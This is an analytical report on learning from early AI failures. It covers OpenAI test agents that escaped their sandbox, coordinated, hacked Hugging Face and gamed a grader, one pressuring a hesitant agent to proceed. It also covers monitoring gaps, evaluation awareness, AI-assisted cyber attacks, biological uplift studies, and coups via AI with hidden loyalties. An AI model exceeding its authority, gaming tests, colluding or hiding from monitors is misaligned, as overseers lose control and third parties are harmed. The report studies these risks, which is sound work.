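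The agents used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day and blocked the weaknesses it had found, then restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. By 8 July, agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they got into Hugging Face's live systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

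Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and its staff connected the two the next day. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for the credentials involved to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

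The agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and quoted a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the right answer through cheating, but concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so days of hacking did not improve the agents' scores.

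METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, both investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Independent investigators have therefore checked the attack more closely than the missed signs in May and June, for which the public relies mainly on OpenAI's account.

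This alignment failure gave plenty of warning. Small failures came first, people noticed several of them, and the eventual harm was limited. The feedback loop failed because nobody connected the small failures to one another. In early July OpenAI closed the routes that the agents had used, but the agents still tended to look for routes and found another within days.

OpenAI later searched its training records and found that agents had increasingly probed for hidden files and tested the limits of their tools during a run that contributed to the main model. Training had then reinforced this behaviour. Investigators found the pattern with monitors they had improved using knowledge from the incident. This supports part of Wentworth's argument, since training was rewarding a fault the developer had not recognised. It also shows that people can uncover such a fault afterwards if they keep good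 records and survive the first serious accident.

### What visible failures reveal about hidden ones

OpenAI's models have misbehaved, and models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also took unauthorised actions in tests during 2026, as did models in runs by the UK's AI Security Institute. The problem is evidently wider than one company's training methods. But people know about these cases because the models failed where someone could see it, so the cases are an unrepresentative sample of whatever faults exist.

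A competent schemer biding its time would have avoided what the Hugging Face agents did. They brought down a service they depended on, got in each other's way, and recorded in their reasoning that they were probably exceeding their authority. Shah had already made a similar point about earlier examples of apparent scheming. Some look to him like a model playing an inept villain from science fiction, and in others a model is protecting values that its developers arguably wanted it to have. If he is right, even a long list of such cases would be weak evidence that a competent schemer exists, and a short list would not rule one out.

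Barak wrote his essay before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, and most of what happened fits his description. The agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat at the task they had been given. His case for monitoring holds up less well, because it depends on copies with different instructions not working together, and agents with separate tasks did work together. They divided up the work, and some put their own task aside to help the group. When one agent hesitated because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm, another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

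None of these agents had the job of monitoring the others, and helping another agent to cheat is very different from sharing a secret plan to take power. Still, a developer should not assume that one copy will report another. It would be better to test this by giving monitors the chance to side with the agents they are checking.

The incident is better evidence about how well people monitor AI systems. OpenAI took about two months to understand behaviour that its agents described openly in their reasoning, and an agent that concealed its reasoning would presumably have been harder to catch. OpenAI maintains that the guardrails it uses for customers would have identified the attack as unsafe. If so, the company can detect more with its safeguards on than the incident suggests. But a dangerous new model will run inside the company before any customer uses it, so gaps in internal monitoring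 matter at least as much as gaps in the safeguards for customers.

Tests could also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run at OpenAI. Recognising a test does not always improve behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew about their test and behaved worse because they were trying to satisfy its grader. But a model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only in the test, and its good results would then be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

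If failures in tests become rarer, developers will need to tell whether models have improved or have become better at hiding their faults. One way to check is to keep old records and search them again whenever monitoring improves. Both the original tests and the later searches should find fewer faults over time if models are improving, but if models are learning to hide, the original tests should find fewer while the later searches keep finding faults that were missed. OpenAI's search after the Hugging Face incident found a good deal, although the company knew by then what to look for.

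## What do defenders learn from AI-assisted cyber attacks?

If people can learn from small failures in any dangerous use of AI, they should be able to learn from cyber attacks. Most hackers want money or secrets now, so they attack constantly instead of waiting for one decisive moment, and their victims usually want to know what went wrong. AI agents can also break into systems without being told to, as they did at Hugging Face, but people still deliberately start most attacks.

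### How hacking could become a catastrophe

Most cyber attacks cost money without killing anyone, and even attacks on essential services have done limited damage. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and staff restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand. To kill millions of people, an attack would have to stop something they need to survive, over a large area, for longer than reserves last. A hospital might run on its generators for a few days, but not through a month-long blackout in which water pumps and fuel deliveries also stopped.

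AI could make such an attack more likely by making hacking cheaper. A skilled hacker's time is expensive, which has partly protected small clinics and water companies that were not worth the effort. An AI agent can try to hack thousands of them in parallel. Many also run the same software, so one flaw can expose them all at once. In May 2017, a malicious program called WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. The UK's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts.

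Simultaneous attacks are also harder to recover from, because a limited number of specialists know how to clean up after an attack. The Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) says victims may struggle to get immediate help during a surge. It describes an FBI alert about ARTEX, a free AI tool used by both legitimate security testers and hackers. In one case from the alert, attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer systems after a compromise affecting customers of a single backup service.

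None of this would be enough to kill millions. Attackers would also have to get from office computers into the equipment that runs power stations or waterworks, cause damage that staff could not reverse by hand, and hit many operators before the first victims could warn the rest. They would also have to want that result, and a ransomware gang needs its victims to be able to pay, though a state at war might want lasting damage. An attack on banks would kill few people directly and become a catastrophe only if it set off something worse, such as a breakdown of government.

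### What AI systems can do in tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps across about 20 computers. It estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to finish. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

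A later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It also finished a second simulation, focused on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished that simulation before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the later version of Mythos Preview was twice as good as the first.

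AISI also tracks how long a cyber task the best models can complete 80% of the time, measured by the time an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. AISI doesn't know whether these results are the start of a faster trend, partly because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more.

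Real networks are harder to attack than these simulations, in which nobody is defending the network, setting off an alarm has no consequences, and the model starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself, but cannot say whether it could break into well-defended ones. A small town's water company may lack the defences that a national grid operator ought to have.

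OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking ability also rose during 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, has two main levels for hacking. Roughly, a "High" model removes bottlenecks that keep people from hacking on a large scale, while a "Critical" one could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February as a precaution, according to the model's system card. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The ratings are OpenAI's judgements, so the seven months between them are only a rough guide to how fast the ability grew.

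OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking ability to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Such staged access is meant to let defenders find and repair flaws before attackers have equally good help. It works only if defenders get access and finish the repairs in time.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and identifies it as sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to move from scouting a network to breaking in, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. In one kind of task,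 Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then reviewed the results in two to ten minutes.

The group had persuaded Claude to help by posing as security firms doing defensive tests. But Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

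Anthropic noticed the campaign, spent ten days working out its extent, banned the accounts and told victims. It then improved its detection and published an account of the campaign for other companies to use. But Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude. A group that loses its accounts can move to another company's model, or run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no developer monitors its use.

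By autumn 2026, many attackers were using tools that anyone could download. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In November, Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, but none of these caused major disruption, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Hackers attacking an internet provider with an AI tool compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to the same outlet's *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

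People were also doing less of the work in the attacks. Google's investigators found a server on which AI agents studied newly published security fixes to identify the flaws they repaired, then attacked websites that had not installed them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Google had never before seen attackers automate both steps without a person involved. Eight months earlier, Google's incident-response unit, Mandiant, had not considered 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches.

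### What defenders gain from so many attacks

Defenders have a growing number of cases to study. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 attacks since 2023 in which someone reported or credibly suspected the use of AI. There were 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. In 2024, AI only assisted human attackers, but in 79 of the 2026 cases it carried out at least part of the attack itself. The database includes only attacks that people noticed and published, so some of the increase may reflect greater interest in the subject. Only 57 of the 289 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers.

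Discovering a single attack can protect many people, because every user can install the fix once it is written. In May 2026, Google found an attack program that it believed criminals had developed with AI to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a large scale. Google worked with the software's maker to fix the flaw before the criminals could carry out their plan, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

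Attackers also make mistakes that help defenders. Google learned about the automated attacks on websites because the attackers had left their server open to the internet. Current AI hacking tools work fast but do little to conceal their activity, and they leave recognisable traces that defenders can search for. The NCSC recommends planting decoys where no legitimate user would go, to raise an alarm and waste the attacking agent's time.

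Google doubts that these attacks will stay so easy to spot. It expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, and greater stealth as the tools improve, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*. Defenders may therefore be learning to recognise clumsy behaviour that attackers' agents will soon no longer show.

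### Where the lessons get lost

Many victims already know, or could easily find out, how to prevent the attacks they suffer. The NCSC saw AI agents exploiting mostly old weaknesses, such as default passwords and badly configured systems. Among large British organisations, 88% of incidents began by one of four familiar routes, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. In these cases the feedback loop fails at its last step, getting a known fix to everyone who needs it.

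Money explains much of this. Boaz Barak notes in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that a security flaw costs a software company nothing until someone exploits it, and even then other people often bear the cost. Hospitals and city governments may be unable to afford full-time security staff. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for Britain's exposure, and in *Cyber chief: UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years* it calls for urgent investment.

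The WannaCry attack shows how long a well-known flaw can remain dangerous. Microsoft had published a fix two months before the attack. Even after the news covered the hospitals it disrupted, not everyone installed the fix. Six weeks after WannaCry, a second program called NotPetya used the same flaw, along with stolen passwords, and did damage that the US government put at about $10 billion.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that this comparison used to be slow and AI is shortening the time users have to install a fix before someone attacks.

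Defenders also have more fixes to install. Software flaws made public each month rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Jonathan Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). The increase could help defenders, since a flaw has to be found before anyone can repair it, but attackers had also exploited 141 of the year's flaws by the end of August, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. False alarms take up time as well. After the makers of one program fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of attack programs that did not work appeared online, and people had to check them all.

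Finally, some victims never notice an attack. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, while it warned 8,500 organisations through its early-warning service that they might have been compromised. The two figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that many intrusions go unreported or unseen. The unseen ones may be the most important. In 2024, US agencies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. Such a state has the same reason to wait as a scheming AI. Defenders can use what they learn from thousands of noisy criminal attacks to close routes the state might use, but those attacks reveal little about what it has already prepared.

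### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The answer depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much attackers gain from a technology compared with defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that the balance can shift simply because both sides invest more. If both sides put little effort into searching a program for flaws, each finds a few, mostly different ones, so more effort gives attackers more flaws that nobody has fixed. If both put in enormous effort, each finds almost every flaw, so most of the flaws attackers find have already been fixed by defenders.

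A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the pattern. Suppose a program has 10 flaws and each side has a chance q of finding each one, independently of the other. An attacker can use a flaw that it finds and the defender misses, so the chance that it has at least one to use is

1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10

When q is 1%, this is about 9%. It rises to 94% when q is 50%, then falls back to 9% when q reaches 99%. Better AI for everyone would therefore make this program much more dangerous before making it safe again.

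The calculation assumes that defenders install every fix immediately. If they find 99% of the flaws but a company has installed only 90% of the fixes, the attacker has a 68% chance of getting into that company. Very good AI for finding flaws would do little to protect a company that is always behind on its updates.

Barak expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, and he thinks AI can help install fixes as well as find flaws. Software companies now have to choose between paying programmers to add features and paying them to remove bugs, but they could do both if AI made programming almost free. AI might also make it practical to prove mathematically that complex, widely used programs do what they should. Even a small charity could have a virtual security team that installed updates and watched its network day and night. If intelligence depends on computing power and well-meaning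 people control most of that power, they should be able to anticipate what attackers will do.

Barak makes an exception for the short run, because attackers may adopt AI sooner. The best reply is that the short run could last long enough for a disaster. The NCSC argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders cannot use AI as attackers do. One likely reason is that mistakes do defenders more harm. A criminal whose agent crashes a server loses one target among thousands, but a hospital whose agent installs a faulty update may shut down its wards. The hospital therefore has to test updates first. Supervising a virtual security team is also hardest for the institutions that most need one.

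The NCSC agrees with Barak about the long run. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that the agency thinks AI will in time be the best defence against AI attacks. But it also thinks AI defence programmes need time to mature, and it tells organisations to get the basics right meanwhile. The attacks of autumn 2026 look like the exception Barak described, so they are poor evidence against his long-run view. Even if he is right, an operator that an attacker can reach today is still at risk.

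### How much time defenders have

When a company restricts its most capable model, defenders with access get a head start that lasts until attackers can download an equally capable one. AISI found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Downloadable models can also be very cheap. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, but an estimated $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far.

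The lag depends on what people measure. Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights became public after its July release, finished AISI's simulated 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anthropic had announced the first model to finish it little more than three months earlier. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models on harder tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

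Four to seven months is short given how slowly organisations install fixes. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that, once fixes were available, organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and about 8% were still open after a year. Suppose that defenders with early access to a model need two months to find a flaw and write a fix. If an equally capable open-weight model appears four months after theirs, organisations will have had only two months to install the fix, and about half of the vulnerable systems will still be open to attack.

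Defenders may have a head start of only days or hours against attackers who study published fixes, because those attackers don't need to wait for a better model. Some operators cannot use even a long head start, because their older industrial equipment is difficult to patch or cannot run modern security controls. They would have to replace that equipment or cut it off from the internet.

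## Which kinds of misuse could succeed the first time?

Releasing a deadly contagious disease or using AI to seize a government could succeed on the first attempt that people notice. A single release of the disease would be enough, and someone who seized a government could stop anyone from investigating how they did it. Defenders might therefore have very few cases of either to study, whereas hackers fail often and publicly enough to provide hundreds.

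### Where AI could help a biological attacker

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to want to cause mass death, learn how to do it, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it. AI could probably help most with learning how, by answering questions that an attacker would otherwise have to ask a specialist, who might call the police. It could also help plan purchases or explain why a step in production keeps failing, but someone would still have to do the laboratory work. AI would not give most people a motive, although a person who had assumed that such an attack was beyond them might start to consider it.

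In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak uses these physical stages to explain why cyber attacks are common while biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare. He thinks biological weapons depend on information more than the others do, because many potential attackers could get the materials and equipment. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin compares eight weapons technologies that AI could improve and likewise considers biological weapons and cyber attacks the most dangerous in the near term.

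Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, had money and trained scientists but failed to make an effective biological weapon. In 1993 it released anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, and investigators learned what the cult had released only after the subway attack two years later. Until then, the authorities could not learn from the failed attack. If AI had helped the cult succeed on its next biological attempt, that attack would have seemed to come without warning.

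### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI helps with the laboratory work is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt a set of tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless. Hong and colleagues randomly chose 77 people to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

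Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had internet access but no AI (6.6%). On the easiest core task, keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

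Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of succeeding at a typical task by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability that AI helps at all. They added this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had registered in advance.

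These models helped surprisingly little, given that they already did better than experts on written biology tests. Novices may have been unable to tell good advice from bad. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks, and people with AI ordered their materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than from a written description. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

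### What the trial can and cannot rule out

A trial may find no significant difference because there is little difference or because the trial was too small to detect one. In the main comparison, people with AI finished 0.79 times as often as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter, or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial like theirs would detect a doubling of the odds of finishing only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

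When choosing the size of the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of participants would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. A panel of biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both groups of participants did much worse than either prediction. Novices evidently find this work harder than experts think, with or without AI.

The trial rules out a dramatic effect from mid-2025 models on what ordinary students could do in eight weeks. If AI had enabled one novice in five to finish, the chance of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been only about 1 in 4,000. But the trial cannot rule out that AI doubled a novice's chance of finishing, and doubling even a small chance of an attack that kills millions would be very bad.

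The trial left out some of the most important stages of an attack. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the separate tasks into one project. Participants were also paid, so the trial did not test whether AI would lead more people to attempt an attack. A committed attacker might work for years instead of eight weeks, and would probably get more out of the models than students with four hours of training. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, especially as the models and people's skill in using them continue to improve.

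### Anthropic's judgements about its 2026 models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new type of weapon.

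Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) treats the model as having reached CB-1, although Anthropic is not fully confident that it has. This does not contradict the 2025 trial, because Mythos 5 is about a year newer than most of the models in the trial, and Anthropic applies the stricter safeguards unless it finds compelling evidence that a model doesn't need them. Anthropic's tests also took place on computers and on paper. On one written virology test, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and experts averaged 0.22, but the trial gives reason to doubt that such a lead would help a novice much in a laboratory.

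Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but found the judgement much harder than for earlier models. The strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from an exercise on protecting crops from an imaginary disease. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

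That is impressive, but there were only six teams. General biologists would have taken the top two places one time in five if the ranking had been random, and they could occasionally have done so even if specialists still had an advantage. There were also no teams without AI for comparison.

Mythos 5 rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to go along with a user's plan even after identifying a flaw in it. When five teams used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not physically test the model's biological designs, so nobody knows which would have worked.

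The model seems most useful to people who already know the subject well. Anthropic found that it helped more with chemistry when users had more expertise, and these users could also catch its mistakes. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 falls short of replacing a world-leading specialist but could significantly help a well-resourced team, a danger that a trial on novices would not measure.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on how the threshold is worded. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's CB-2 threshold used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert support. Anthropic rewrote it to cover models that could replace world-leading specialists, and calls the change a clarification. But helping a team is easier than replacing such specialists, and Mythos 5 looks closer to the old threshold than to the new one.

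In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again put the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that this judgement relies mostly on exercises with people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Despite the uncertainty, Anthropic added safeguards, restricting advanced biology in the public version of each model and reserving the less restricted version for vetted users.

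### Why biological attacks teach defenders so little

The first problem is that serious attempts at biological attacks are rare. If they happened once every 20 years on average and AI doubled that rate, the chance of a decade without an attempt would fall from 61% to 37%. Ten years without one would therefore be weak evidence that AI had made no difference. A government might need most of a century to detect the doubling, compared with the weeks a bank needs to detect a doubling in fraud.

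Near misses are more common than attacks, but hard to recognise. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes five cases in which people used Claude in ways that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic could not say they meant any harm, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. One wanted help with a grant application. The users had got round regional blocks and obscured the purpose of their research, which is suspicious, but a scientist in a blocked country might do the same just to keep working.

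Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days. The company may have prevented a disaster, or it may only have hindered medical research. It will probably never find out which, because research towards a vaccine and research towards a weapon can look the same until someone uses the result.

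Waiting for the first clear case is especially dangerous with a contagious disease, because it can keep spreading after the attacker has finished. If each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infections has about 1,000 new cases and the twentieth has about a million. Doctors who mistake the first few hundred cases for flu could lose most of the time available to contain the outbreak.

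Even after an attack, people may not agree on what happened. Scientists and intelligence agencies have argued for years about whether COVID-19 came from wild animals or a laboratory accident. If an AI-assisted attack looked like a natural outbreak, governments might spend years strengthening the wrong defences.

### What defenders can study instead

If researchers repeated the 2025 trial with each new generation of models, a rise in the number of people who finished would be a warning. They would need larger groups, or easier measures of partial progress, to notice a moderate rise. They would also need to work quickly. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their trial ended, and by June Anthropic had released a model it considered more capable than any it had tested before.

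Another approach is to test the defences. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders to avoid supplying parts of a dangerous virus. Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could design orders that would get past this screening and still work. By the test's criteria, it succeeded against at least one screening method for two of ten viruses. Anthropic is not confident that the result would carry over to real orders. Still, screening companies can study such results, improve their methods and run the test again. The improvement protects people only if other suppliers adopt it, because an attacker will look for a supplier that hasn't.

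Responding to natural outbreaks is practice for responding to a biological attack. Early detection, fast vaccines and better protective equipment work against a disease whether or not someone released it, and Barak recommends building up all three. He also notes that COVID-19 showed how far governments will go in an emergency, including telling whole populations to stay at home. But an outbreak that starts in one market is easier to contain than one that an attacker starts in ten airports, and police don't learn how to catch an attacker beforehand from natural outbreaks.

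AI companies could help deter misuse by monitoring how people use their models. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who is thinking of using an American model for something illegal. The officer might as well try if the worst that can happen is a refusal, but trying becomes much riskier if the company could detect the request and expose the plan. But monitoring can fail unnoticed. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on conversations with its own contractors for 11 months.

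Barak expects restrictions on models to work only temporarily, since people will eventually be able to download models that give similar help. The value of that time depends on whether governments use it to improve screening and outbreak response, which would protect people from an attacker that no AI company can see.

### How AI could remove the people who stop coups

Anyone who wants to seize a country by force needs other people to help, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Special forces commanders refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even an established dictator needs soldiers to obey orders and civil servants to run the government.

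Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check. They mean AI systems that are better than the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects would be best placed to use such systems for a coup, and the danger extends to established democracies.

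This check depends heavily on how many people must cooperate. As a simplified example, suppose a coup needs 20 people in key positions, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or warning someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is about 12%. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance that the other five all cooperate is about 59%. In practice, people influence one another and one refusal can lead to many, so replacing them matters even more.

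Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. In the simplest, AI systems are openly loyal to the person in charge. A government might replace some of its soldiers and officials with AI to save money, and set the systems to obey the head of state. The arrangement might look like normal military discipline until the head of state gave an illegal order.

Another possibility is a hidden loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users but secretly serves someone else. For example, the head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave perfectly for the army that buys it, but to obey him when it receives a particular message. Testers would face much the same problem as with a scheming AI, but because a person would have had to put the loyalty there, colleagues, computer records or training data might reveal it.

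The last route is exclusive access to AI systems far better than anyone else's. A few officials or executives who controlled such systems might use them to plan, persuade and hack until they had enough power to attempt a coup. They could gain much of that power through activities that each looked legal. Restricting powerful models to a small group can therefore increase the risk of a coup, even though it helps keep the models from biological attackers.

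### Why a successful coup is hard to correct

Suppose a president loses an election and uses loyal AI systems to stay in office. People would notice at once, and might understand exactly how it happened. But to reverse it they would need a court, parliament or army that could overrule the president, and a coup takes over those institutions. The feedback loop therefore breaks at the point of applying a fix.

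Dictatorships have usually ended eventually, for example when guards changed sides, officials stopped cooperating, or the dictator died without an agreed successor. AI guards might never change sides, and a ruler could set them to obey a chosen heir. A coup in one country would not by itself be a catastrophe for humanity, but it could become one if that country's lead in AI let the new rulers dominate everyone else.

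If an AI-enabled coup happened first in a small country, larger countries could learn from it and might add safeguards to their own armies. But the most capable AI is likely to appear first in countries that are already powerful, where a coup would be hardest for others to reverse.

Many ordinary coups have also failed, so there is a long record to study. But many failed because people refused to take part, and AI would remove that protection. For example, soldiers' refusal to attack the Russian parliament during the 1991 Soviet coup attempt is not evidence that AI systems would refuse the same order.

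### How plausible is an AI-enabled coup?

Martin considers a related but more extreme outcome, in which a totalitarian regime uses AI to gain permanent control of the world. He rates its plausibility as low and its severity as moderate to high. Totalitarian states have been rare, and he thinks a more likely result is somewhat more authoritarian government, from which people could recover. He makes an exception for AI that is very good at persuasion, because its effects are hard to analyse. He acknowledges that his ratings are first impressions. A coup in a single country would also require much less than control of the world.

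The plotters would also have to trust their AI. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter observes that a successful AI-enabled coup would be evidence that alignment works, since the AI systems could have kept power but gave it to the person who asked for it. The commenter also thinks an attempt would make an AI takeover easier, because the plotters would rely on AI to seize power and could not easily use people to keep it in check. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups already accept a high chance of prison or death.

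Some early stages of a seizure of power could be visible. Barak is concerned about laws that do not anticipate AI capabilities such as identifying anonymous people or watching everyone at once, and about courts and legislatures that adopt AI more slowly than the executive. Journalists can report on both while there is still time to respond. But a government can usually offer an innocent reason for each step, such as saving money or catching criminals, and its supporters may believe it, so the public could see every step towards a coup and still disagree about whether one was under way.

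### Oversight or good character?

One defence would be to build AI systems that refuse to take part in misuse. In its published guidelines for Claude's character, Anthropic asks Claude to avoid helping anyone concentrate power illegitimately. Barak shares the aim but thinks relying on an AI's character for this is "doomed to fail".

Barak would not want an AI to have the independence it would need to stop a coup by itself. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks about US surveillance were good for civil liberties, but he does not want an AI that leaks classified information whenever it sees fit. An AI would also often know too little to judge whether it should act. A soldier can go home, read the news and talk to neighbours, while an AI system on a classified network may see nothing except its task. Armed forces need their systems to behave predictably, so Barak expects them to demand models that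 refuse less often.

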